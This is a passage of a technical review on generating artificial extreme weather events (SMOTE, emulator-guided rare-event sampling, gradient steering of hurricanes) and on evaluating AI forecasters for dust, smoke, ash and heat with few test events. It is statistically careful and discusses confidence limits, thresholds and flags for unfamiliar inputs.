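3. Pick a random number *u* between 0 and 1, and add the new case *x* + *u*(*y* − *x*), which lies on the straight line between the two.

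On mammography data, decision trees trained on these new points recognised rare cases better than trees trained on many plain copies. Training on copies also produced much larger trees, probably because the trees fitted the exact repeated values.

In *Application of geostationary satellite and high-resolution meteorology data in estimating hourly PM2.5*, Vu, Bi and colleagues (2022) applied the technique to smoke from the Camp Fire, which burned in Northern California for 17 days in November 2018. They trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to estimate PM2.5 across California for each hour of October and November. Its inputs included satellite data, weather data and same-hour readings from the five nearest monitors. Only 4,819 of the 246,181 readings (2%) were 100 micrograms per cubic metre or higher. The team added two synthetic readings for each of these, which raised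 the share of high readings to 5.7%.

They tested the model separately on readings left out of each tree's random sample, on groups of monitors left out of training, and on blocks of time left out of training.

| Data left out | R² without SMOTE | R² with SMOTE | Root mean square error without SMOTE | Root mean square error with SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random readings | 0.86 | 0.92 | 9.52 | 10.44 |
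| Monitors | 0.75 | 0.84 | 14.93 | 12.36 |
| Blocks of time | 0.79 | 0.85 | 11.89 | 14.88 |

R² improved in all three checks, but the error grew in two of them. Both can't happen on the same readings if R² is the share of variation explained. For the check on blocks of time, the variance of the readings would have had to rise from about 670 to about 1,480, yet Vu and colleagues state that they scored the model on the original readings only. Their R² may therefore be a squared correlation, which can rise while errors grow if the estimates follow the ups and downs better but are further off in scale.

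Adding two synthetic cases for each real one has roughly the same effect as giving rare days a weight of 3. In the earlier example of rare smoky days, this weight raises the forecast that minimizes squared error from 39 to 72. In the Camp Fire maps, SMOTE raised the estimates for 16 November, when readings were highest. But Vu and colleagues found that the model still underestimated high concentrations, and they did not report a separate error for those concentrations.

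The test was also easier than forecasting. The model had readings from nearby monitors for the same hour. Each block of time covered only about six days, so the training data always included other days of the same fire.

### Why interpolation stops at the worst reading

A synthetic case interpolated between two real cases has a value between theirs for every variable. The highest reading in the Camp Fire data was 707 micrograms, so no synthetic reading could exceed 707. The random forest has the same limit because its estimates are averages of readings in its training data.

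Interpolated cases can also be physically inconsistent. With a threshold of 6 metres per second, the dust emission formula described earlier gives 400 units of dust for a wind of 10 metres per second and 5,600 for a wind of 20. A synthetic case halfway between them has a wind of 15 and 3,000 units of dust, but the formula gives 2,025 for that wind. The error is small when the rare cases are similar, but a handful of severe storms may differ widely.

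The technique gives no information about how likely an event is, because the developer decides how many cases to add. Vu and colleagues acknowledge that this choice is arbitrary.

Generative networks are a more flexible way to make new cases from old ones. *Physics-Informed Diffusion Model for Generating Synthetic Extreme Rare Weather Events Data* (2026) proposes a diffusion model that generates satellite images of rapidly intensifying cyclones to train systems that detect them.

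### Copying the simulations that are heading for an extreme

A physics-based model can produce events beyond the record if it runs for long enough, but it spends most of that time on ordinary weather. To get ten seasons of a kind that occurs once in 1,000 years, researchers would need to simulate about 10,000 seasons. Rare-event sampling concentrates the computing on promising simulations. An idealised version has three stages:

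1. Simulate the first part of the season 100 times from slightly different starting states. Keep the ten runs most likely to end in an extreme, drop the other 90, and make ten copies of each run kept.
2. Alter the copies slightly so that they diverge, and simulate the next part. Again keep ten runs and copy each ten times.
3. Alter the copies again and simulate the last part. Ten of the 100 runs reach the extreme.

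The three stages take 300 partial simulated seasons instead of 10,000 full ones. Each stage kept a tenth of the runs, so the probability of the extreme is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000.

The example assumes that every extreme season looks promising at each stage. Some don't, so practical algorithms choose runs at random, favour the promising ones, and correct for this with weights. Each run gets a selection strength *V*, which is higher for more promising runs. The algorithm makes exp(*V*)/*w̄* copies of it on average, where *w̄* is the average of exp(*V*) over all runs. If *A* is the quantity of interest, such as a week's mean temperature, and *N* the number of runs, the probability that *A* exceeds a level *a* is approximately

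*P*(*A* > *a*) ≈ (*w̄*/*N*) × Σ **1**(*A*ᵢ > *a*) × exp(−*V*ᵢ)

where **1** equals 1 for runs that exceed the level and 0 for the rest, and *V*ᵢ is the strength that run *i* had when the algorithm last selected it. After several rounds of selection, *w̄* also includes the averages from the earlier rounds.

If 90 of 100 runs have exp(*V*) = 1 and ten promising runs have exp(*V*) = 9, then *w̄* is 1.8. The number of ordinary runs falls to about 50, and the number of promising ones rises to about 50. In the final count, each promising run counts as 1.8/9 = 0.2 of a run and each ordinary run as 1.8. If ten of the 50 promising runs and no ordinary ones reach the extreme, its probability is 10 × 0.2/100, or 2%. Without the copying, the original ten promising runs would have produced about two extremes, which gives the same 2% but a fifth as many examples to study or train on.

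### An AI emulator that chooses the runs

Judging which runs are promising is difficult. The usual method favours runs that are already hot. This works for seasonal averages, but a region's temperature in late July is a poor predictor of a heatwave in August.

Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, used a learned forecaster instead. They trained an emulator, based on the Pangu-Weather architecture, on 100 years of output from PlaSim, a simplified climate model with grid cells about 300 km across. The target was the mean temperature of the first week of August over France or the US Midwest. The team started 400 PlaSim runs on 2 July. The emulator made 100 forecasts from each run ten days before the target week, five days before it and on its first day. Each time, the algorithm copied or dropped runs according to the average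 heat forecast.

PlaSim is cheap enough that the team could also simulate 50,000 summers without any selection and use them as the truth.

| Method | Runs | Return periods it estimated correctly |
|---|---|---|
| PlaSim without selection | 400 | Up to about 50 years |
| PlaSim, favouring runs that are already hot | 400 | Up to about 100 years |
| PlaSim, with the emulator choosing runs | 400 | Up to 50,000 years, the limit of the check |
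| Emulator alone | 50,000 | Wrong even for events expected once a decade |

The emulator produced heatwaves at the wrong frequency, but it ranked PlaSim's runs well enough to find the hottest ones. Learned models that underestimate extremes can therefore still help find them, if they forecast higher values for the runs that become more extreme.

Lancelin and colleagues' method needed less than a hundredth as many PlaSim runs as plain simulation to produce the same number of once-in-10,000-year heatwaves. At a speed-up of 100, 400 runs yield about four such heatwaves, compared with 0.04 from plain simulation. The speed-up for estimating the probability equally precisely was also above 100 in the Midwest, but in France it peaked at 25 and fell to 10 for the rarest events. They attribute the fall to sampling error, and the gap between the regions to soil moisture, which PlaSim simulates but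 which is not among the emulator's inputs.

These figures exclude the emulator's computing time. The emulator ran about ten times as fast as PlaSim, though on different hardware. For each 37-day PlaSim run, it made 100 forecasts each of 17, 12 and 7 days, or 3,600 forecast days. By that ratio, the forecasts took nearly ten times as much computing time as the simulations, which would cut a hundredfold speed-up to about ninefold. For a detailed weather model, which can be 10,000 times slower than its emulator, the added time would be negligible.

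The heatwaves are as physically credible as PlaSim itself, because its equations produced them, apart from a tiny change to the surface pressure each time the algorithm copied a run. Maps of the average weather before and during the most extreme three-day heatwaves closely resembled those from the 50,000 summers. But many of the rarest Midwest heatwaves descended from the same few runs, so they are less varied than their number suggests.

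The probabilities are accurate for PlaSim but may not be for the real world, which the study did not examine. They also depend on the starting state. The team began every run for France from the 2 July state that had led to the hottest target week in the emulator's training data, so a return period of 10,000 years means 10,000 repeats of that summer. Starting the runs in spring would remove most of this dependence.

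### Steering a hurricane with gradients

In September 2022, Hurricane Fiona moved north across the Atlantic to Nova Scotia. Ten years earlier, Hurricane Sandy had turned sharply west and struck the US East Coast. Hakim and Agrawal looked for the smallest change to the weather around Fiona that would have produced a storm like Sandy.

They used NeuralGCM, which combines equations of motion with a learned correction. The model is differentiable, which means that software can trace a forecast backwards and calculate how a small change in each starting value would alter the result. The researchers then adjusted the starting state in the same way that developers adjust a network's weights during training. Their loss was

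*J* = (*h* − *g*)² + α*D* + β*T*

Here *h* is the forecast height of the 1,000 hPa pressure surface near Sandy's landfall point, and *g* is a very low target of −1,000 metres. A lower height means a deeper storm. *D* is the average squared change to the starting temperatures. *T*, which penalises unrealistic noise, is the average squared change in the heights of the pressure surfaces during the first hour. The constants α and β set the strength of the penalties *D* and *T*.

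The search ran for 1,000 rounds. In the first 200, Fiona's forecast position moved from Nova Scotia to the mid-Atlantic coast, and after that the storm deepened. Its forecast pressure after two days was 919 hPa, compared with 976 hPa in the unaltered forecast and 940 hPa for Sandy. Four other hurricanes became Sandy-like storms, with pressures from 922 to 936 hPa.

Most of the effect came from weakening a trough in the jet stream and moving it slightly west, so that it merged with the hurricane. Changing only the hurricane's surroundings produced a storm of 954 hPa, while changing only the hurricane barely changed the forecast.

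The storm's depth depends on the penalty for altering the starting state. With no penalty it reached 896 hPa, with five times the standard penalty 940 hPa, and with ten times 950 hPa. A search like this can exploit flaws in the model, because any error that deepens the storm lowers the loss. Hakim and Agrawal partly tested for this by running the altered state through two finer-resolution versions of NeuralGCM, whose corrections were trained separately. The storm was only slightly weaker, at 927 and 929 hPa. The trough was also about as cold as the coldest balloon measurements in that region for the time of year.

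A more serious problem is that the search used a grid of roughly 300 km, which can't resolve a hurricane's core. The unaltered forecast gave Fiona a pressure of 985 to 990 hPa for most of the period, while the real storm's was 930 to 935. The hurricane may therefore matter more, and the trough less, than the experiment suggests. Hakim and Agrawal want to repeat the experiment with a detailed physics-based model.

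Nobody knows how likely the altered storm is. The researchers made 1,000 forecasts from random changes of similar size, and none came close to it. Its chance under those random changes is therefore probably below 0.3%, and could be far lower.

### Working backwards from a known disaster

Gradient search stays close to one real starting state. Lin, Chien and colleagues (2026), in *Extremes on Rewind*, tried a broader approach with cBottle-video, a generative model that produces 66 hours of global weather at once. They fixed the last frame to a real extreme and had the model generate 1,000 possible weather histories leading up to it.

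The histories varied widely, but many were doubtful. Before the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave, all 1,000 began warmer than the real weather, by up to 5.8 K, and then stayed about that warm, whereas the real heat built up quickly. A forecasting model trained on them might learn that heatwaves persist but not how they form. The method also starts from an extreme that has already happened, so it adds new routes to a known event rather than creating a worse one. Lin and colleagues used a model that its developers had not tuned for this task, and expected some physical inconsistencies.

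### Does training on artificial events help?

The best evidence that large amounts of artificial weather can improve real forecasts concerns average skill. In *Long-Range Distillation*, Martin, Brenowitz and colleagues (2025) took an AI model trained on reanalysis and ran it for 90 years from each of 200 starting dates. After removing the runs that became unstable, they used the remaining 15,000 or so years of simulated weather to train models that forecast a week's mean temperature four weeks ahead. They then adapted these models to ERA5.

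Models trained on simulated years as well as ERA5 beat otherwise identical ones trained on ERA5 alone. One, a simple linear model, describes the weather as a combination of recurring patterns. With ERA5 alone it could use only 50 patterns before it began to overfit, but with the simulated years it could use 350. With the extra training, it was modestly better than ECMWF's ensemble over North America and Eurasia, and worse over Central Africa and the tropical oceans. Martin and colleagues scored all weeks from 2018 to 2022 together, so the result doesn't show whether the extra training improved forecasts of record-breaking weeks.

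*Deep Learning Imputation of Missing Radius of Maximum Winds (Rmax) Values* (2026) found no benefit from pretraining on synthetic cyclones. The study estimates the distance from a cyclone's centre to its strongest winds, which is missing from many historical records. The team pretrained networks on two synthetic collections, one with 40,000 Atlantic storms and the other with 10,000 years of storms worldwide, then fine-tuned them on real cyclones. These networks did no better than networks trained only on the real cyclones, which provided just 3,300 or so short sequences for the main version. In both synthetic collections, the strongest winds were too close to the centre and their distance from it varied too little. The team concludes that the networks probably had to unlearn this during fine-tuning.

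The two studies differ in many ways, but together they suggest that artificial data must match the real distribution of the quantity being forecast, and that adding more of it can't make up for a mismatch. Simulated ash images had the same problem, and the better simulation behind VACOS improved results on real ash.

A lower average error doesn't guarantee better warnings. *TailWeather* (2026) describes an experiment with real extremes in which a small network learned to correct FourCastNet's finished forecasts, with more weight on extreme places and days. The correction cut the wind error at day seven by 30 to 55%, but detection of extreme events got worse for every hazard, lead time and test year. Anyone who adds artificial extremes to a training set should therefore measure hits and false alarms on real events as well as average error.

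Training models on extremes produced by rare-event sampling or gradient search is still mostly a proposal. *Probabilistic forecasts of extreme heatwaves using convolutional neural networks* (2022) described work in progress on training forecasting models with heatwaves from rare-event sampling. Lancelin and colleagues expect their simulated heatwaves to be valuable training data for emulators. Jonathan Weare of New York University, who worked on that study and on the cyclone removal experiment, argued in Meteorological Technology International that just lengthening the datasets won't work, and that AI models can help decide which extremes to simulate. Hakim and Agrawal suggest training purely data-driven models on controlled amounts of their artificial storms.

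Researchers could test artificial storms by extending the cyclone removal experiment. They would add the artificial storms to the training data without strong storms, retrain FourCastNet and see whether it can then forecast real Category 5 storms. Training five networks would take about 140 GPU-days, at about 28 each. NeuralGCM's storms from the 300 km grid would be a poor choice, because ERA5's grid is more than ten times finer and the network might learn that strong storms have no core.

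### Severe dust, smoke and ash

None of the simulation studies made artificial dust, smoke or ash, but their methods are most promising for dust, because severe dust storms arise from the weather. The algorithm could copy the runs for which an emulator forecasts the strongest winds over the Gobi, and a dust model could then calculate the emissions. The weather model would need a much finer grid than PlaSim's, since small errors in wind cause large errors in dust. Developers could also use the weights in the training loss, so that the network trains on many severe storms but still learns how rare they are.

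For smoke, researchers would have to choose where fires start and then sample the hot, dry, windy weather that spreads them. The resulting probabilities would cover the weather but not the chance of ignition. Eruptions don't depend on the weather, so for ash the method could only find rare winds, such as those that would carry ash from a long Icelandic eruption over Europe's busiest airports for a week. The chance of the eruption would still have to come from the geological record.

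## What a handful of test events can show

Only tests on real events can show whether artificial extremes, or any other remedy for scarce examples, improve forecasts. The most severe storms, fires and eruptions are few, although each produces thousands of rows of data.

### How much a row is worth

Suppose researchers test a smoke model on five episodes, each covering 20 monitors for 48 hours. The test set has 4,800 rows. But if the model gets a plume's path wrong, it will be wrong at many monitors for many hours, and those rows all record the same mistake. Statisticians measure this repetition with the intraclass correlation ρ, the correlation between two rows from the same event. If there are *n* rows in total and *m* in each event, the effective sample size, meaning the number of independent rows that would give an equally precise score, is

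*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

| Intraclass correlation ρ | Effective sample size of the 4,800 rows |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4,800 |
| 0.01 | 453 |
| 0.1 | 50 |
| 0.25 | 20 |
| 1 | 5 |

When events have many rows, the formula's result is close to the number of events divided by ρ. More monitors or longer records of the same events then add almost nothing, and only more events help.

Suppose the model catches 80% of hazardous hours overall, but its hit rate varies between episodes with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Then ρ, the correlation between rows from the same episode, is 0.2² / (0.8 × 0.2) = 0.25, and the 4,800 rows carry about as much information as 20 independent ones. The standard error of the 80% is 9 percentage points, compared with 0.6 if the rows are treated as independent. With only five episodes, a 95% confidence interval extends about 2.8 standard errors each way instead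 of the usual two, so it runs from about 55% to 100%.

Zhang and colleagues tested 162,751 heat records. If those records came from 30 heatwaves, and the errors within each heatwave were perfectly correlated, the confidence bands for heat should be about 74 times as wide. Real errors are less correlated than that, so 74 is an upper limit for 30 heatwaves.

A better method is to resample whole events: draw events at random with replacement, recalculate the score, and repeat this thousands of times to see how much the score varies. *Naming places makes AI models fabricate disaster damage* (2026) applies the method to disaster images, because images of one disaster share a place, a date and imaging conditions. *AI4Fire* (2026), which tests language models on wildfire tasks, has 224 images for smoke detection, but they come from only 17 fires. It resamples fires and then widens the confidence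 intervals by 11.5%, which matches a standard correction for 17 groups. For five groups, the same correction would widen them by 58%.

Weather has no clear boundaries between events, so Wessel and colleagues resampled blocks of five consecutive days. Blocks of one and ten days led to the same conclusions about heat. All the blocks came from 2022, so the intervals can't show how much the results would differ in another year.

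### Three out of three

Suppose a model detects all three eruptions held out of its training data. A model with a true hit rate of 37% would do the same about 5% of the time, since 0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37 is about 0.05. At 95% confidence, the true hit rate could therefore be as low as 37%. For *n* hits in *n* events, the lower limit is 0.05 to the power 1/*n*.

| Events caught | Lowest compatible hit rate (95% confidence, one-sided) |
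|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% |
| 3 of 3 | 37% |
| 10 of 10 | 74% |
| 9 of 10 | 61% |
| 59 of 59 | 95% |
| 92 of 93 | 95% |

Claiming a hit rate of at least 95% therefore requires 59 test events with no misses, or 93 with one miss. At the return periods Aubry and colleagues estimate from geological records, 59 VEI 4 eruptions would take about 100 years to occur, and 59 VEI 5 eruptions about 940 years.

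These limits assume that the test events are independent and resemble the ones to come. The three test eruptions for the Etna detectors all came from one volcano, so they provide little evidence about Iceland. The limits also assume that nobody chose the events for their outcome. Kheder and colleagues illustrate Foehn's smoke forecasts with the 2022 fires in the Gironde, south-west France. Five days ahead, Foehn placed the smoke over a bird reserve beside one of the fires. This shows that such a forecast is possible, but one success is compatible with a hit rate of 5%, even if the case was picked at random.

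The same uncertainty applies to false alarms. A model that raises none in 300 quiet days could still have a false-alarm rate of 1% a day, or three to four a year. At that rate, most of its warnings would be false in a town that has a severe dust storm every few years.

### Two models, ten storms

Comparing two models on the same events removes some of the uncertainty, because both are tested on the same difficult cases. Suppose model A catches eight of ten storms and model B catches five of those eight. They differ on only three storms, all in A's favour, and equally good models would produce that split by chance one time in eight. At least five differences, all in A's favour, are needed to bring the chance below 5%.

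The size of the errors can mislead too. Suppose A's forecast of peak PM10 is 400 micrograms per cubic metre closer to the truth than B's in one severe storm, and 10 micrograms further away in each of the other nine. A's average error is 31 micrograms lower. A sign-flip test checks whether this could be luck. If the models were equally good, each of the ten differences could as easily have gone the other way, so the test reverses the signs in all 1,024 possible combinations and recalculates the average each time. Every combination gives an average at least as far from zero as 31, because the one large difference outweighs the other nine combined. The average is therefore no evidence that A is better. B was closer in nine storms out of ten, which would happen about 1% of the time if the models were equally good, so B is probably better in ordinary storms, but the data include only one severe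 storm.

Cyclones are common enough for firmer comparisons. In the tests by Chalumeau and colleagues, FGN had better track scores for 90% of the 2025 storms, which would hardly ever happen by luck, even if only 22 storms had remained after the exclusions. FourCastNet 3 had better track scores for 58% of at most 125 storms. This is much weaker evidence, since tossing a coin for each storm would give a split that uneven roughly one time in ten.

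### Choosing the threshold

A lower threshold for "severe" gives more test cases, but most of them are moderate. Zhang and colleagues note that researchers often set the threshold at the 95th percentile because their samples are small. Ten years of daily data contain about 180 days above that level and only about four above the 99.9th percentile. In the California smoke record, roughly 40,000 readings exceed 35.5 micrograms per cubic meter and 1,832 exceed the hazardous level of 225.5.

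Results at a moderate threshold may not hold at a higher one. Wessel and colleagues scored heat forecasts at thresholds from the 90th percentile up to the local record. WeatherNext 2's advantage over the physics-based ensemble stayed at 22 to 24% at every threshold, but the physics-based ensemble's underforecasting got worse as the threshold rose. Heat exceeded the 90th percentile 1.14 times as often as that ensemble's probabilities implied, and the local record 1.48 times as often. Testing only at the 90th percentile would have given the correct ranking of the two ensembles but missed most of the underforecasting seen for records.

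Raising the threshold leaves fewer cases. It also makes the reference data less reliable, so it is harder to tell which cases are real. Of the cases above the 90th percentile in ERA5, 65% were also above it in the HRES analysis, but for records the share was only 51%.

Researchers also have to decide how close a forecast must be to count as a hit. *Does Your Wildfire Prediction Model Actually Work, or Just Score Well?* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) scored the same forecasts of fire locations under different rules. When a forecast had to match the exact grid cell and time, the weather model ClimaX ranked ninth of 11. When near misses counted, it ranked third. Under the loosest rule, the team's own model rose from second to first. The test data covered only October 2024, so the rankings might also change in another month.

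Developers can avoid choosing a favourable threshold by fixing it from past data before the test, as Wessel and colleagues did, and by reporting scores at several thresholds with the number of separate events each score is based on.

### A 97% score from 120 photographs

Wilkes, Pering and McGonigle (2022), in *Semantic segmentation of explosive volcanic plumes through deep learning*, trained neural networks to mark the pixels of a photograph that show an explosive volcanic plume. Such networks could help estimate a plume's height, which ash forecasts need. The team labelled 120 images by hand and used ten-fold cross-validation, testing on 12 random images each time. Three networks had average accuracies of 97.1 to 98.0%. Wilkes and colleagues warn that accuracy in use will almost certainly be lower, because so few images can't cover the conditions at volcanoes around the world.

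High accuracy is also fairly easy to reach, because the training images had about six background pixels for every plume pixel. A network that never marked a plume would classify about 86% of those pixels correctly. The threat score, which leaves out correctly classified background, ranged from 0.68 to 0.98 across the ten groups for one network. An earlier check covered 614,400 pixels, but they came from only six scenes.

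Random splitting made the test easier as well. Of the 120 images, 34 show Stromboli in Italy, so nearly every test group included images of Stromboli while about 30 others were in the training data. Keeping all images of a volcano in the same group would have tested the networks on unfamiliar volcanoes. Only three images show eruptions above the moderate "Vulcanian" class, so even a perfect score would provide little evidence about the eruptions most dangerous to aircraft.

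Wilkes and colleagues then tried the networks on a video of Yasur, in Vanuatu, in which low cloud mixed with the plume. All three networks missed most of the plume and marked large areas without any. They gave some patches of cloud a higher probability of being plume than some patches of actual plume, so no threshold could have separated the two. The labelled set included 11 images of Yasur, so the errors were probably due to the weather rather than an unfamiliar volcano.

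### Borrowing events from other places

Pooling events from many regions quickly increases the count, but the pooled result may describe none of the regions well. If a dust model catches 48 of 50 storms in the Sahara and two of five in northern China, its pooled hit rate is 91%. The Chinese result is compatible with a true rate of 8%, and the Saharan result gives a service in Beijing no reason to expect better. Researchers can publish the hit rate for each region beside the pooled one. *Geospatial foundation models and deep learning for climate resilience* (2026), a review, also recommends reporting where a model was tested and describing the environment there, since conditions can differ widely even within one country.

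Holding out whole regions or years tests whether a model works outside the regions or years it was trained on, and the score can differ greatly from that of a random split. *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling* (Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer, 2026) cites a global map of the abundance of nematodes, which are tiny soil worms. The map's R² was 0.46 when researchers split the data at random and 0.19 when they held out whole areas.

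The lower figure isn't always the right one. In a simulation of forest biomass, holding out whole areas greatly overstated the error when the training points were spread evenly across the map. Linnenbrink and colleagues recommend that test points be as far from the training data as the places where the model will be used. A dust model meant for towns 100 km from the nearest monitor should be scored at monitors about 100 km from its training data. For unprecedented storms, the test storms should be more severe than any in training, which the cyclone experiment achieved by removing every strong storm from the training data.

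Holding out groups doesn't add events, and it leaves less data for training. *Evaluating the Generalizability of Foundation Models for Extreme Environmental Events* (2026), the California smoke benchmark, held out whole fires, but because some fires overlapped, the same hours appeared in both the training and test data. Dust can also cross several regions on the same day, so data from a test region may need to come from different days than the training data. Ten years of data contain at most ten years to hold out, and far fewer of them may include a severe storm.

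### Testing inside a simulation

A simulator can produce thousands of eruptions, with the correct answer known for each. Testing on more of them narrows the confidence interval only for the model's hit rate in the simulator. VACOS detected 98.6% of the ash in simulated satellite scenes but about 60% of the ash pixels in a real cloud. Testing on more simulated scenes would have made the first figure more precise, but would not have shown how much lower the rate was in the real cloud.

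Simulated tests are more informative when a model fails. A dust model that can't forecast simulated storms stronger than those in its training data is unlikely to forecast real ones, which are more complicated. Success in the simulator shows only that the model might also succeed on real storms. Researchers can also easily use simulation to check the evaluation method itself, by estimating the hit rate from three simulated events and comparing it with the rate over all of them.

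### Scores that weight the tail

The threshold-weighted continuous ranked probability score, or twCRPS, avoids the forecaster's dilemma by counting every day. For a forecast distribution *F* and an outcome *y* it is

twCRPS = ∫ *w*(*z*) [*F*(*z*) − **1**(*y* ≤ *z*)]² d*z*

The weight *w*(*z*) is usually 1 at or above a threshold *t* and 0 below it. This weight gives the score Van Velthoven and colleagues used for heat records, with *t* in place of the record and the other symbols unchanged. Lower scores are better.

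In the earlier example, PM2.5 is 20 micrograms on 95% of days and 400 on the other 5%. If *t* is 200, a forecast that gives 400 a probability of *p* scores 200*p*² on an ordinary day and 200(1 − *p*)² on a severe one.

| Forecast | Average score on severe days only | Average score on all days |
|---|---|---|
| 400 every day | 0 | 190 |
| 20 every day | 200 | 10 |
| 5% chance of 400 every day | 180.5 | 9.5 |
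| 50% chance on the riskiest tenth of days, 0% on the rest | 50 | 5 |

The last forecaster can recognise the days when smoke is possible, which include all the severe days. That forecaster scores best across all days, although the one who always predicts 400 scores perfectly on the severe days.

The twCRPS still depends on how many severe events the test contains. If no outcome in the test reaches *t*, a forecast that gives such values no probability gets the best score, so a model that rightly gives an unprecedented storm a small probability would score worse than one that gives it none. Wessel and colleagues could score heat records because heat is widespread and smooth enough to provide large samples. They warn that sample size may limit the evaluation for rarer events, such as cyclones or extreme rain.

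### Live trials

In a live trial, forecasters run a fixed model on each new day and record its forecasts before the outcome is known. This keeps test events out of the training data and makes the model use the same imperfect inputs as a real service. Such a trial would reveal faults like AIFS-COMPO's poor start from operational data, which a test on the reanalysis would have hidden.

Live trials are slow, however. A service with one severe dust storm every two years would need 118 years to collect 59, and most developers will have replaced the model long before then. Hits from an old version are weaker evidence about a new one. Even correctly forecasting 11 major dust events out of 11 would be compatible with a hit rate of only 76%. Results also depend on complete records, including misses, which a service could keep by logging every warning and every severe event from the first day.

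### Flags for unfamiliar inputs

A model could also flag inputs unlike its training data, so that forecasters know when to rely on a physics-based model instead. Forecasters usually can't tell from the forecast alone that the input was unusual. *Robustness Test for AI Forecasting of Hurricane Florence Using FourCastNetv2* (2025) found that a model started from random numbers still produced coherent weather.

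A simple way to flag unreliable forecasts is to measure how far an input lies from the training data, giving more weight to the variables that matter most to the model. *Watching Trade from Space* (2026), which estimates trade at ports from satellite images, reports an average rank correlation of 0.25 between such a distance and the error across 60 random splits of the US ports. A large distance can warn that errors are somewhat more likely, but it is a poor guide to the error in any single forecast.

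*Towards a Certificate of Trust* (Raonić, Mishra and Lanthaler, 2025) tested a more elaborate flag on weather data. One network was trained to forecast humidity over South America 12 hours ahead, using MERRA-2 data from 2016 to 2021. A second network learned which pairs of starting state and outcome were common in the training data. It then estimated how likely each new pair of input and forecast was, and unlikely pairs were flagged. The test used 2023 data from South America, Australia and Oceania, Africa and Asia. The flag correctly separated large errors from small ones in 96% of cases. A randomly chosen forecast with a large error was rated less likely than one with a small error 99% of the time.

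It was important to base the flags on the forecast as well as the input. In a test on simulated fluid flow, flags based on the input alone failed, and the type of flow that looked most familiar had large errors.

The humidity result is the closest measurement to the hazards here, but data from another continent is easier to detect as unfamiliar than an unusually severe storm in a region the training data covers. The flag's threshold is 1.5 standard deviations below the median value for training samples. If those values follow a normal distribution, it would flag about 7% of ordinary forecasts, or 24 days a year for a daily forecast. With one severe storm a year, about 24 out of 25 flags would be false alarms, even if the flag caught every storm.

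Tsakonas, Ivaldi and Mouret (2026), in *Native Extrapolation Awareness in Flow-Based Conditional Generation*, train the forecasting model itself to flag invalid inputs. Their model turns random noise into a forecast along a path that is normally almost straight. They train it to take a crooked path when the input is invalid, so the path's shape serves as the flag. They report near-perfect detection, including on temperature forecasts. When there are no real examples of invalid inputs, the method makes them by slightly altering valid ones. A severe dust storm is a rare but valid state of the atmosphere, so success on altered inputs may not carry over to real storms.

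Unfamiliar inputs are harder to flag in forecasts several steps ahead, because the model takes its own output as input from the second step onwards. *Nipping the Butterfly Effect in the Bud* (2026) describes one-hour forecasts that looked real to experts but that a small classifier could tell apart from ERA5. The model's inputs are therefore slightly unfamiliar even on ordinary days. A very sensitive flag would go off in every long forecast, while a less sensitive one might miss a storm.

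None of these studies tested flags on severe dust, smoke or ash. Such a test would also have few events to work with, and a flag that goes off in three out of three severe storms could still miss most of the next ones.
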